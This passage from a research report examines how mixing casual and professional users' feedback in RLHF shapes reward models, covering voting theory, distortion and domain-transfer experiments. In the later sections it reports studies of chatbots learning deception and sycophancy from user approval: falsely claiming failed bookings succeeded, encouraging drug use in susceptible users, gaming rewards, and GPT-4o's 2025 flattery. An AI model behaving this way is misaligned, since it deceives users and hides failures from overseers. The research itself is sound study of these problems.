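The largest comparison by occupation is *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), which analysed more than 100,000 side-by-side votes from users of a service run by Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. It found that a user's profession, as well as the topic, strongly shaped which models the user preferred. This is the best evidence so far that preferences vary with people's work. But people voted on answers to their own questions, so some of the variation may come from what they asked. A lawyer's question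 about a lease is likely to differ from a tenant's, even when both count as the same topic.

*SciArena* (2025) has a similar limitation. In its first eight months, the site collected over 20,000 votes from researchers comparing pairs of answers that draw on scientific papers. Showing a few thousand of those pairs to lay people would give a direct estimate of how often the two groups disagree, and of whether they disagree more when one answer contains an error. MedArena's pairs could serve the same purpose.

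Some newer professional tests don't ask for an overall preference. *Xpertbench* (2026), from ByteDance, instead scores answers against written criteria. Its 1,346 tasks cover 80 categories, including finance, law and healthcare. The criteria make it easier to see why an answer scored poorly, but they can't show whether a professional would have chosen it.

### Votes without consequences

Most of the people in these experiments judged answers to somebody else's problem. Shekar and colleagues asked participants to imagine being the patient, and found no significant difference in their willingness to follow accurate advice, inaccurate advice or doctors' advice. Schneiders and colleagues asked participants about their confidence in acting on legal advice, but the legal problems were not their own. People with something at stake might read more carefully, or might want reassurance even more.

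Clinicians on MedArena ask their own questions, but the site tells them to leave out protected health information, which excludes many of the detailed cases where a general answer could be dangerous. They also vote before treating anyone, so they may find out that an answer was wrong only after voting.

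## What theory says about pooling different users' preferences

When experts and lay people prefer different answers to the same question, a single reward model trained on both groups' choices will score one group's preferred answer higher.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A user describes a plan and asks for an opinion. Answer A agrees with the user, and answer B corrects a mistake in the plan. Casual users prefer A 70% of the time, while professionals prefer it 20% of the time. Casual users supply 68% of the comparisons, which is roughly the share of non-work messages on ChatGPT, though not all of those are casual. The pooled preference for A is then:

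0.68 × 0.70 + 0.32 × 0.20 = 0.54

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if people prefer A with probability p, A's best-fitting score exceeds B's by ln(p/(1 - p)). If p is 54%, A scores about 0.16 higher, so training pushes the chatbot towards A for everyone, including the professionals who would pick B four times out of five.

| Comparisons used for training | Preference for A | Score of A minus score of B |
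|---|---|---|
| Casual users only | 70% | 0.85 |
| Professionals only | 20% | -1.39 |
| Both, 68% from casual users | 54% | 0.16 |
| Both, but professionals leave feedback half as often | 60% | 0.43 |

The choice flips to A when casual users supply 60% of the comparisons, so they can supply a majority without A being chosen. This threshold depends on how strong each group's preference is. If casual users preferred A only 55% of the time, they would have to supply 86% of the comparisons for A to be chosen.

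Training can magnify even a gap as small as 0.16. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the idealised result of training as multiplying the chatbot's original odds of giving an answer by exp(k × score), where k reflects how hard the developer pushes towards high scores. If the chatbot originally gave A and B equally often, it would give A 54% of the time when k is 1, 83% when k is 10 and 96% when k is 20.

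Real reward models only sometimes favour agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) tested publicly available reward models on questions where the user had stated something false. For each question, the researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

### When an uneven mix causes bias

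The pooled result above assumes that the reward model cannot distinguish the two groups. If every professional mentioned their job in the prompt, a flexible enough reward model could learn from the same data a gap of -1.39 for those prompts and 0.85 for the rest, so the casual majority's preferences would not override the professionals'.

An uneven mix would still make the estimate for professionals less precise. If they supply 320 of 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of their estimated gap is about 0.14. If they supply only 20, it is about 0.56, and the estimate could easily come out at -0.8 or -2. But it would have no particular tendency to drift towards the casual users' preference, and collecting more professional comparisons would improve it, even if the casual ones multiplied just as fast. (Some training methods deliberately discourage large differences in scores, which would pull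 a poorly documented group towards the majority.)

An uneven mix of users need not bias the reward model if the prompt reveals which kind of user is asking and the model can represent how their preferences differ. The model's estimates will still be less precise for the rarer kind of user.

Statisticians have a similar result for prompt shift. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression* (2024) explains that standard training still converges on the right predictions if the model can represent the true relationship and the shift is "suitably well-behaved", which roughly means that the training data must cover the kinds of question that come up later. If the model can't represent the true relationship, its errors depend on which questions are common. For instance, a straight line fitted to a curve will be closest to the curve where most of the data lie. *When is Importance Weighting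 Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) traces this point to Hidetoshi Shimodaira's 2000 work, which found that giving rare cases more weight matters when the model can't represent the true relationship.

Hidden context can cause bias. For example, a nurse may ask about a dose without mentioning the ward, so the reward model can use only the pooled preference.

Limited capacity can have the same effect even when the nurse mentions the ward. A very simple reward model might add some points for agreeing with the user and some if the prompt mentions nursing. Both answers to the nurse's prompt get the nursing points, so these cancel out in the comparison. The model's best option is then to award 0.16 points for agreement to everyone, including nurses. To score agreement differently for nurses, it would need a term for the combination of nursing and agreement.

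A language model has enough capacity for such combinations, but capacity can matter in less obvious ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model can score an answer lower than its alternative even though every rater preferred it. This can happen because the same few weights have to fit all the comparisons. If thousands of other comparisons favor some feature of the answer the raters rejected, the best overall fit may get the unanimous comparison wrong. The proof assumes that the model adds up fixed features of each answer, though later work extended the result to richer models. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how often they occur.

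Bias can also arise when a preference for a feature such as warmth carries over from one context to another, especially if the reward model has seen few professional comparisons in which the warmer answer lost. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a related theoretical loss, in which training on one fixed weighting of qualities concentrates the chatbot on answers that suit that weighting but may do worse when a later use calls for another. Experiments are needed to measure how far warmth carries over in real reward models.

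### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, instructions or passing mood. In the paper's hypothetical example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from wealthy families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, and a poorer student who doesn't hear about the grant may be unable to afford college.

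When there is hidden context, Bradley-Terry training provably ranks answers by their Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the probability that people prefer it to an alternative, averaged over the alternatives. With two answers, this gives the same ranking as a majority vote, but with three or more the result can differ.

To see how, add to the invented example an answer C that makes the same correction as B, but clumsily. For simplicity, suppose all casual users prefer A to B and B to C, while all professionals prefer B to C and C to A. A beats each of the others 68% of the time, so its Borda count is 68%. B beats A 32% of the time and always beats C, for an average of 66%, so A narrowly wins. If C then appears in comparisons twice as often as A or B, with everyone's preferences and the share of casual users unchanged, A's average stays at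 68% but B's rises to 77%, and the reward model ranks B first.

The effect of a casual majority therefore depends partly on which answers the developer shows people. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the order of two answers reverses when a third answer's share of the sample rises from 2% to 4%. The problem remains even with an infinite number of comparisons. Halpern and colleagues describe a proposed remedy that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others in the set, but the developer then has to decide what counts as a close resemblance.

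The Borda count also tends to favour compromises. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer a medium length. Medium-length summaries rank first, although they have the lowest average value to users. A chatbot trained this way might give an answer to the paracetamol question that bores the curious person and still leaves out what the nurse needs.

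The theorem assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. No real reward model meets these conditions, which is the main objection to using the theorem to describe practice. Some developers also reduce each set of votes to the majority's choice before training. In the three-answer example, the data would then show A winning both its comparisons and would omit the professionals' 32%.

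Hidden context is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, the Borda count ranks answers by their average value to users. Raters' moods may add this kind of variation, but a difference between casual and professional needs doesn't, because it systematically favours particular answers. The researchers also proved that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone.

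The researchers proposed a test for hidden context, in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They use these ranges to calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that the text explains, and attribute the rest to hidden context. They tried this on Anthropic data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. In one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when they mixed the two without labels.

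A developer could run the same test on casual and professional comparisons to see whether r² falls when they are mixed. A fall would suggest that the two groups want different things for reasons that the text doesn't reveal. But the original test mixed data on helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict outright, so it may be less sensitive to a subtler difference between casual and professional users. r² also differed between the two unmixed datasets, so a single low value would be hard to interpret without a baseline.

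When the researchers scored answers by the pessimistic end of each predicted range, one version of their reward model ranked a harmful answer above a safe one on 13% of prompts designed to provoke harm, compared with 25% for a standard model. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, versus 68% for the standard model. This suggests that a chatbot that can't tell who is asking should avoid answers that some users would find very bad, even if most would like them.

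A more direct remedy, proposed in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024), is to specify the context first and then model what people prefer in that context. The paper notes that raters agree with one another as little as 65% of the time, and links this to ambiguous prompts.

### Distortion

A vote records which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Suppose 10% of users are professionals who badly need a particular warning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning is worth 1 to them and any other answer is worth 0. To everyone else, the warning is worth 0 and any other answer is worth 0.0475, so they barely care which they get. If professionals choose the warning 99% of the time and everyone else chooses it about 45% of the time, the vote is a tie. Yet the warning is worth 0.100 to the average user, and the alternatives only 0.043.

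This example follows a proof in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025). The paper defines distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average value a chatbot could provide to the average value it provides after training. A distortion of 1 is perfect. In the example, choosing an alternative instead of the warning gives a ratio of about 2.34.

The analysis assumes that each user follows their own Bradley-Terry formula and picks the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1% of the time. If each user supplies only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.34. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It trains the chatbot to win at least half of the head-to-head votes against any rival version, instead of giving each answer a score.

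Standard RLHF has a weaker guarantee. When there is no limit on how far training can move the chatbot from its starting point, the upper bound on the distortion is about 5.5. In practice, developers keep the chatbot close to that starting point, which can make the distortion far worse. Suppose most comparisons involve a popular answer that the chatbot hardly ever gives. The reward model will fit those comparisons well but may rank two less popular answers in the wrong order. Those two may be the only realistic choices for a chatbot that has to stay close to its starting point.

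These results describe worst cases, and a typical set of users could lose much less. Gölz and colleagues also leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared answers come from the same chatbot being trained, which is roughly what happens when ChatGPT shows a user two of its own answers. And they treat each prompt separately, so their results can't show whether votes on birthday poems affect answers about medicine.

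The average result can also be good when the result for a minority is bad, as in the simulation with PRISM's American participants. Gölz and colleagues measure only the average and leave fairness to later work, so a developer who switched to Nash learning would still need to check separately how professionals fared.

### Whose judgments should count

Even if we knew exactly how much every user cared, we would still have to decide how to weigh one person against another. Writers on this question often cite Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting system can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) concedes that the theorem doesn't apply directly to RLHF, because it concerns rankings rather than scores, but argues that every way of combining preferences still involves a value judgment. *Social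 Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) recommends using voting theory to decide whose feedback to collect and how to combine it.

One way to pool preferences is to give every user an equal vote. Marmor (2005) argues in *Authority, Equality and Democracy* that fairness requires an equal distribution of political power. Although a chatbot isn't a government, more than a billion people use ChatGPT, and its developer has no obvious right to decide that a lawyer's taste in answers matters more than a cleaner's. Giving professionals extra votes would also tend to favor people who already have more money and education. Shirali and colleagues likewise regard equal weights as the natural starting point and say that unequal ones need "strong justifications".

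Counting clicks, however, gives a hundred votes to someone who rates a hundred answers and none to someone who never rates any. Giving users equal influence would require limiting how much each one counts and finding some way to represent people who seldom react.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue instead that power should be proportional to what people have at stake, and that equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, as they arguably are in national elections. Stakes are clearly unequal in the Pell Grant example. In the worked example, counting each professional's comparison slightly more than 1.4 times would be enough to make B win. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, accept that votes can have different weights but object to Brighouse and Fleurbaey's way of setting them. Weighting by stakes also has a practical difficulty, because the father with a feverish child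 has a great deal at stake, but giving his vote more weight doesn't help him recognise the right dose.

The case for weighting votes by competence is strongest when an answer is simply right or wrong. Suppose nurses identify the correct dose 90% of the time and lay people 55% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The most accurate way to combine their votes gives each voter a weight of ln(p/(1 - p)), where p is the chance of being right. One nurse then counts as much as about 11 lay people. If lay people are right less than half the time, perhaps because the wrong answer is friendlier, their weight becomes negative, so their votes count as evidence for the other answer.

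*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) points out that anyone who defends democratic methods by their results has to show that rule by experts couldn't achieve the same results. But competence is hard to identify. John Stuart Mill proposed extra votes for the better educated in 1861, and critics have long replied that educated people may share biases that cancel out their advantage. A developer who treated using a chatbot for work as a sign of competence would also give extra weight to people who can't judge its answers, such as a small-business owner who can't spot a bad clause in a contract.

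Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that how a developer should choose raters and use their judgments depends on what the judgments are for. Raters may be applying the developer's own standards, providing evidence, or exercising authority on behalf of the public. For evidence on whether a drug dose is correct, the developer should choose raters for their expertise, but for evidence on whether a community finds a phrase offensive, the raters should be representative of that community. Coyne would give a representative group real authority over political controversies, while a company may largely decide for itself whether its chatbot sounds excited or neutral.

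Coyne therefore recommends collecting judgments about different qualities separately, so that a vote for an answer's friendly tone doesn't also count as a vote for the wrong dose it gives. He acknowledges that someone still has to choose how much weight tone and accuracy each get in the final score.

If B's correction is true, the 70% of casual users who prefer A aren't entitled to be told that their plan is sound, though they may have good reason to ask for a kinder version of B. If the two answers differ only in taste, equal votes seem fair, but a vote may not be needed, because a chatbot can give different people different answers, while an election must choose one government for everybody. In the worked example, giving everyone A matches people's preferences 54% of the time. Giving A to casual users and B to professionals would raise this to 73%, if the chatbot could tell the two groups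 apart.

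## What controlled experiments show about transfer between domains

Experimenters can measure how far preferences learned from one kind of question carry over to another by training a model on one kind of preference data and testing it on another. None of the experiments below compares exactly casual and professional data, so their results apply here only by analogy.

How to interpret the results also depends on the baseline. Suppose a reward model trained on recipe questions picks the better answer in 80% of recipe pairs but only 65% of medical pairs. If it picked the better answer in 55% of the medical pairs before training, the recipe data helped, even though the 15-point gap between domains looks like harm. If training on medical data would have raised that figure to 85%, the recipe data was still a poor substitute.

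### From Reddit posts to news articles

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested how well preference tuning carries over from informal to formal writing. They trained two small open models on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then had the models summarise news articles. GPT-5-nano judged whether each summary was better than a reference summary.

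The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a chatbot on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. GRPO uses a reward model to score several new answers to each prompt and reinforces the above-average ones. For the "AI-made" pairs, a larger model wrote a new summary, and the researchers labelled it as better than the original.

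| Training | Win rate on Reddit posts | Win rate on news |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% |
| Imitating Reddit summaries | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| Imitation, then DPO on Reddit preferences | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| Imitation, then GRPO on Reddit preferences | 62.6% | 58.8% |
| Imitation and DPO on AI-made Reddit pairs | 90.5% | 62.9% |
| Imitation and DPO on AI-made news pairs | 95.8% | 78.5% |

The DPO model's win rate was almost 32 points lower on news than on Reddit posts, and the researchers describe such models as over-specialised. But its win rate on news was more than three times what it had been before training. The GRPO model had a gap of under 4 points but did hardly any better on news than the DPO model. DPO's gap was larger because it did better on Reddit posts, so a developer who cared about news would have had little reason to prefer either method.

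The last two rows come closer to showing the effect of using data from the wrong domain, because the same AI model made both sets of pairs. On news, training with news pairs gave a win rate 15.6 points higher than training with Reddit pairs. The number of pairs mattered much less, since cutting the news pairs by 90% lowered the win rate by only 1.4 points. However, about 10% of the summaries from the news-trained model followed a template that opened with "The article discusses". The AI judge did not seem to penalize this, though people reading many of the summaries might have.

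Informal preferences were therefore useful for a formal task but did not replace relevant data. Both tasks involved summarising, though, and a question about a recipe probably differs more from one about a drug dose than these two tasks did from each other.

Karouzos and colleagues also trained models on votes from a Reddit forum for engineers and tested them on questions from a cooking forum. The gaps between win rates in the two domains were close to zero, but this doesn't show that the training transferred. Llama's gap was small because it started out better at cooking. DPO raised its win rate on engineering questions from 54.6% to 60.7%, and on cooking questions only from 61.4% to 61.5%.

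When the researchers then told the AI judge to penalise answers in the wrong style for the forum, the DPO model's cooking score fell to 57.6%. In one answer about putting vegetables under a roasting turkey, the model dwelt on smoke, dripping fat and the risk of fire. This transfer was from a profession to a hobby, and this report is concerned with the reverse, but a general-purpose judge could just as easily miss that an answer doesn't suit a hospital ward.

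A third test trained models on requests about cybercrime and tested them on requests about violence. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that learning to refuse cybercrime requests did not transfer to violence. But most of the methods had barely worked on cybercrime, so there was little to transfer. The exception was KTO, which learns from answers individually labeled good or bad, much like thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. With KTO, the share of safe answers from the other model, OLMo-3-7B, rose from 36% to 75% on cybercrime and from 48% to 76% on violence.

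### Reward models on unfamiliar data

While the experiments on summaries and forums measured what chatbots wrote, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested reward models directly in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They mainly studied whether a strong model can learn from a weaker model's labels, but for comparison they also trained strong reward models on the original labels. The table shows how often these comparison models, built on Llama-3.1-8B, agreed with the labels in each of three datasets about helpfulness.

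| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6% | 67.8% | 71.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | 61.0% | 79.3% | 73.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 64.7% | 71.3% | 77.3% |

Anthropic Helpful has fairly short exchanges, with preferred answers averaging 56 tokens. In HelpSteer3, prompts average 565 tokens and preferred answers 389. If professional questions tend to be long and detailed, training on Anthropic Helpful and testing on HelpSteer3 is the nearest parallel to transfer from casual to professional use. The model trained on Anthropic Helpful agreed with the HelpSteer3 labels 11.6 percentage points less often than the model trained on HelpSteer3.

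The loss was nearly the same, at 11.7 points, when a reward model trained on long, detailed examples was tested on short chats. The datasets also differ in who made the judgments (people for the first two, GPT-4 for UltraFeedback), so the loss could come from unfamiliar questions, different preferences or both. Le and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these causes.

Reward models sometimes scored higher on a dataset when they were trained on a different one. A model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, scored 89.3% on it, while models trained on two other safety datasets scored 92.6% and 96.5%. Perhaps the other datasets had cleaner labels or made the same distinction more clearly.

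Averaged over all the datasets and both model families, training on the wrong dataset lowered performance by 5.2 points. Replacing the original labels with those of a much smaller model lowered it by only another 1.2 points with the simplest method. In this setting, finding relevant questions mattered more than finding a better judge. But the small model had learned from labels in the same dataset, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of replacing nurses with people who know nothing about nursing.

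*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer case of general chat data helping with specialist tasks. The researchers trained reward models on UltraFeedback, which they treat as general chat, and tested them on pairs of answers about maths and code. They used six language models with one to eight billion parameters.

Explicit reward models, the usual kind, have an added part that produces a score. Implicit reward models have no such part, and their score depends on how much more likely the language model is to write an answer after training than before. When both kinds were trained on the same data, explicit models picked the better answer 75% of the time on UltraFeedback and 62% on maths and code, while implicit models did so 65% of the time on UltraFeedback and 72% on maths and code.

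Both results are well above chance, but explicit and implicit models trained only on maths reached 97% on maths and only about 51% on chat and code. Maths training apparently didn't help even with code, another technical subject. "Professional data" is therefore too broad a category to predict transfer. Adding many programming comparisons might not help nurses at all, and adding general chat might help them more.

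Some failures that seem to be caused by a change of subject may be caused by a change of wording. When Razin and colleagues kept the UltraFeedback questions but paraphrased the answers or translated them into French or Spanish, the explicit reward models' accuracy fell from 75% to 67%. This drop was about two-thirds as large as the one on maths and code.

### Tastes for lists, jargon and vague answers

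A reward model can also carry a preference for a style from one subject to another. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for five such preferences: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to increase one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They then compared four reward models' choices with people's.

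The reward models disagreed with the majority of people in about 39% of the pairs. Disagreement was highest for jargon and vagueness, at over half, and lowest for lists, because people favored them about as much as the reward models did.

The researchers then examined 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one answer used a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one used jargon. The link to the data is fairly clear for lists but less convincing for jargon, since such a slight tilt doesn't obviously explain why the models' preferences for jargon differ so strongly from people's. The data explained the models' preferences for length and vagueness even less well.

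Bharadwaj and colleagues got stronger evidence by changing the data. They added pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature lost, then trained the reward models further. The models' disagreement with people fell by about 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but only 3 for length. For flattery, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the models already favoured flattery less than people did and the extra training widened the gap.

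A preference for jargon is almost the opposite of what one would expect a reward model to learn from casual users. It could still hurt professionals if the model treats technical words as a sign of expertise. A nurse might welcome "hepatotoxicity" in an answer about paracetamol but would still need the right dose. The study didn't compare data from casual and professional users, so it can't show whose choices produced any of these preferences.

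### Harmful labels and a politeness control

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, tested how much a small, narrow dataset can change a reward model that has already seen millions of comparisons. They further trained two Skywork reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers about either medicine or finance. Both answers in a pair sounded plausible, but one gave harmful advice, and the researchers labelled that one as better.

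They then tested the models on 799 new pairs from eight fields, including law, careers and home safety. Before this training, the Llama-based reward model never chose the harmful answer. It chose the harmful answer 88% of the time after training on medical pairs and 98% after training on financial pairs. Its overall score on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, fell by only about 5 points, so a developer who relied on that score could have missed the change.

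This is an extreme case, because the labels were deliberately wrong in every pair. Casual users sometimes reward a pleasant mistake, but they don't choose the dangerous answer every time. The experiment shows that a preference can spread from one field to all the others tested, but not how far a weaker, less consistent preference would spread.

For the control, which is closer to ordinary feedback, Puri and Prakash trained another copy of the reward model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was preferred. Although nothing in this data favoured harmful advice, the reward model now chose the harmful answer in 9.5% of the test pairs, including 22% of those about medicine and 13% of those about law.

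It also scored sound answers only 3 points higher than harmful ones on average, down from 37. A smaller scale doesn't matter by itself, since a developer can multiply all the scores by a constant. But the average lead also shrank relative to its own spread, from 2.8 standard deviations to 1.3, which is consistent with the new mistakes.

So training on a harmless matter of taste can make a reward model worse at judging something more important. Whether this would happen in practice is less clear, because the control model's last round of training used only politeness pairs, while a developer could mix in comparisons about accuracy and safety. The control model also almost never chose the harmful answer on a separate set of general questions, such as what the user should do when bored.

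### Does warmth make chatbots less accurate?

If casual users reward warmth, the effect on professionals depends partly on whether a warmer chatbot makes more mistakes. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, using five models, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o. They had the answers in real chatbot conversations rewritten in a warmer style with the same content, then trained the models to imitate the new versions.

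The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average, with increases of 8.6 points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 4.9 points on trivia. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11 points when the user expressed a false belief and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. But scores on standard tests of general knowledge and arithmetic hardly changed, except for a drop in general knowledge in the smallest model.

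To check whether any further training would raise error rates, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. This suggests that warmth caused the increase in errors, though the two styles may have differed in other ways.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) object in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the comparison needs a version of the data with its style unchanged. They collected 15,870 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT, and trained some models on the original answers and others on warm rewrites of them. The table gives their results on medical questions.

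| Model and test | Before training | Original ShareGPT answers | Warm rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical exam | 59% | 57% | 56% |
| Qwen3-8B, medical exam | 66% | 63% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1, medical exam | 68% | 58% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical reasoning | 43% | 42% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B, medical reasoning | 49% | 37% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1, medical reasoning | 47% | 37% | 37% |

Training on ordinary chats caused nearly all of the drop in medical accuracy, and the warm rewrites changed the scores by no more than 2 points. This weakens the case that warmth harms medical accuracy, but strengthens the broader concern about general chat data. It is the most direct evidence here that training on everyday conversations can make a model worse at professional questions.

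The ShareGPT evidence also concerns imitation rather than preferences. The models learned to write like the ChatGPT of 2023 or earlier, when people shared those chats, and some of the old answers may have been worse than what the newer models would have written. A reward model trained on choices between good modern answers would not have this problem. ShareGPT also isn't purely casual, since people share chats about work too.

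In the two studies, one control model trained without warmth lost accuracy and the other mostly did not. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations as the 1,617 used by Ibrahim and colleagues, and they left the control's answers unchanged instead of making them cold. Either difference might explain why the results differed.

Shi and colleagues then built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. They made one version in which every answer was warm and another in which the tone depended on the subject, with direct answers for maths and professional ones for medicine. Training on the all-warm version lowered scores far less than training on ShareGPT did on most tests. Llama's score for avoiding common falsehoods, for instance, stayed at 74% with the all-warm version but fell to 65% with ShareGPT.

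But on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, all three models scored lower with the all-warm data than with the varied-tone data. Llama's score fell by 23 points with the warm data and by 8 with the varied data. Qwen's fell by 9 with the warm data and rose by 20 with the varied data. The varied data also included firm answers to users who wanted agreement, so tone may not fully explain the difference. Still, this result is less favourable to empathy than the paper's title is.

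### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Imitating warm answers is different from learning what earns approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the latter in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. A Llama-3-8B chatbot talked to simulated users, who rated its answers with approval or disapproval. The researchers trained the chatbot directly on these ratings with KTO, then repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

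In one setting, users asked a chatbot for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see what the tool had done, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drug use. Those who wanted encouragement approved when they got it, so the chatbot learned to encourage them.

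Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible in this way, while the rest approved of sensible advice. The chatbot still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and gave the others appropriate advice. Feedback from the other 98% didn't prevent this because descriptions of the users' characters let the chatbot tell the groups apart. The effect persisted when the descriptions no longer called the susceptible users gullible.

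If nurses' messages identify them as nurses, a chatbot might learn to serve them well from a small share of feedback. But a chatbot could also learn to please a small professional group with answers its members can't check, and good average ratings could hide this. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no change in the version with 2% susceptible users.

The obvious precautions worked only partly. In the therapy setting, adding safety data did little to reduce the behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the training set, although scores on the standard tests improved. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot then began talking users out of their trips, which is harder to detect.

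All the users were language models, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad advice. The experiment therefore shows what a chatbot can learn from such feedback, but not how many real users would give it.

Puri and Prakash describe experiments from 2025 in which models that learned to game a reward then misbehaved in other ways, including sabotage, but those experiments didn't involve user feedback. In the PRISM-X experiment, training on paid participants' preferences made chatbots more sycophantic. Evidence about ordinary users comes mainly from deployed systems such as GPT-4o and Meta's social chatbots.

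### The experiment that would test the worry directly

Daniels-Koch and Freedman described part of the problem in *The Expertise Problem* (2022), before ChatGPT was widely used. They pointed out that a judgment's reliability depends on who gives it and how well that person knows the relevant part of the task. Standard methods treated all judgments as if they came from the same distribution, so the researchers extended an existing benchmark to let others test methods that account for expertise.

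None of the experiments above both varied the share of casual comparisons in the training data and measured performance on professional questions. Singh and colleagues came close when they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%, but they tested the models on questions like those on Arena. Karouzos and colleagues compared whole datasets, and Williams and colleagues varied the share of susceptible users, not casual ones.

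A fuller version of the test proposed earlier could start with 10,000 comparisons in which professionals judged answers to questions from their own work. Researchers would train one reward model on these alone and others on the same comparisons plus 10,000, 20,000 or 90,000 casual ones. They would then test each model on new professional questions to see whether accuracy fell as the casual data grew, which would mean the casual data was interfering with what the model learned from professionals, or rose, which would mean it was helping.

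A second series would keep the total at 10,000 comparisons and replace a growing share of the professional ones with casual ones. If accuracy fell in this series but held steady in the first, the problem would be too few professional comparisons rather than too many casual ones. A developer could then fix it by adding professional comparisons, without discarding any casual ones.

To find out why accuracy changed, the researchers would need both groups to judge both kinds of question. Lay people's judgments of professional questions would show the effect of different preferences or missed errors, and professionals' judgments of casual questions would show the effect of unfamiliar subjects. Repeating the training with and without a line about the asker's job would test whether hidden context affected accuracy.

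Each test pair should include an error that several experts agree on, and in half the pairs the wrong answer should be written more warmly. If two reward models made different choices on 10% of the pairs, about 2,000 pairs would usually be enough to detect a 2-point difference in accuracy. At $25 per judgment, the rate assumed earlier for doctors, one judgment per pair would cost $50,000, and a panel of three would cost $150,000.

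Experts would also grade answers from chatbots, each trained on a different reward model's scores, without knowing which chatbot wrote which answer. A reward model could make more mistakes on the test pairs without affecting its chatbot much, if the chatbot seldom writes answers like the ones the reward model misjudges. The chatbots could also differ a lot when the reward models differ only slightly, since training can magnify a small difference in scores.

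## What deployed systems trained on user reactions have shown

OpenAI and Meta have both trained chatbots on users' reactions and described what happened. Neither company ran an experiment that varied the share of casual data and had professionals grade the results, but their accounts show how deployed models changed when users' approval counted towards the reward.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

In spring 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI updated it every few months by combining many small changes to its training. The update that reached all users on 25 April included fresher data and changes to how ChatGPT used memory and feedback. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

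OpenAI's updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", but doesn't explain what that signal was. A new reward can weaken an old one's influence even if the old one's weight stays the same, because training favours the answers with the highest total score.

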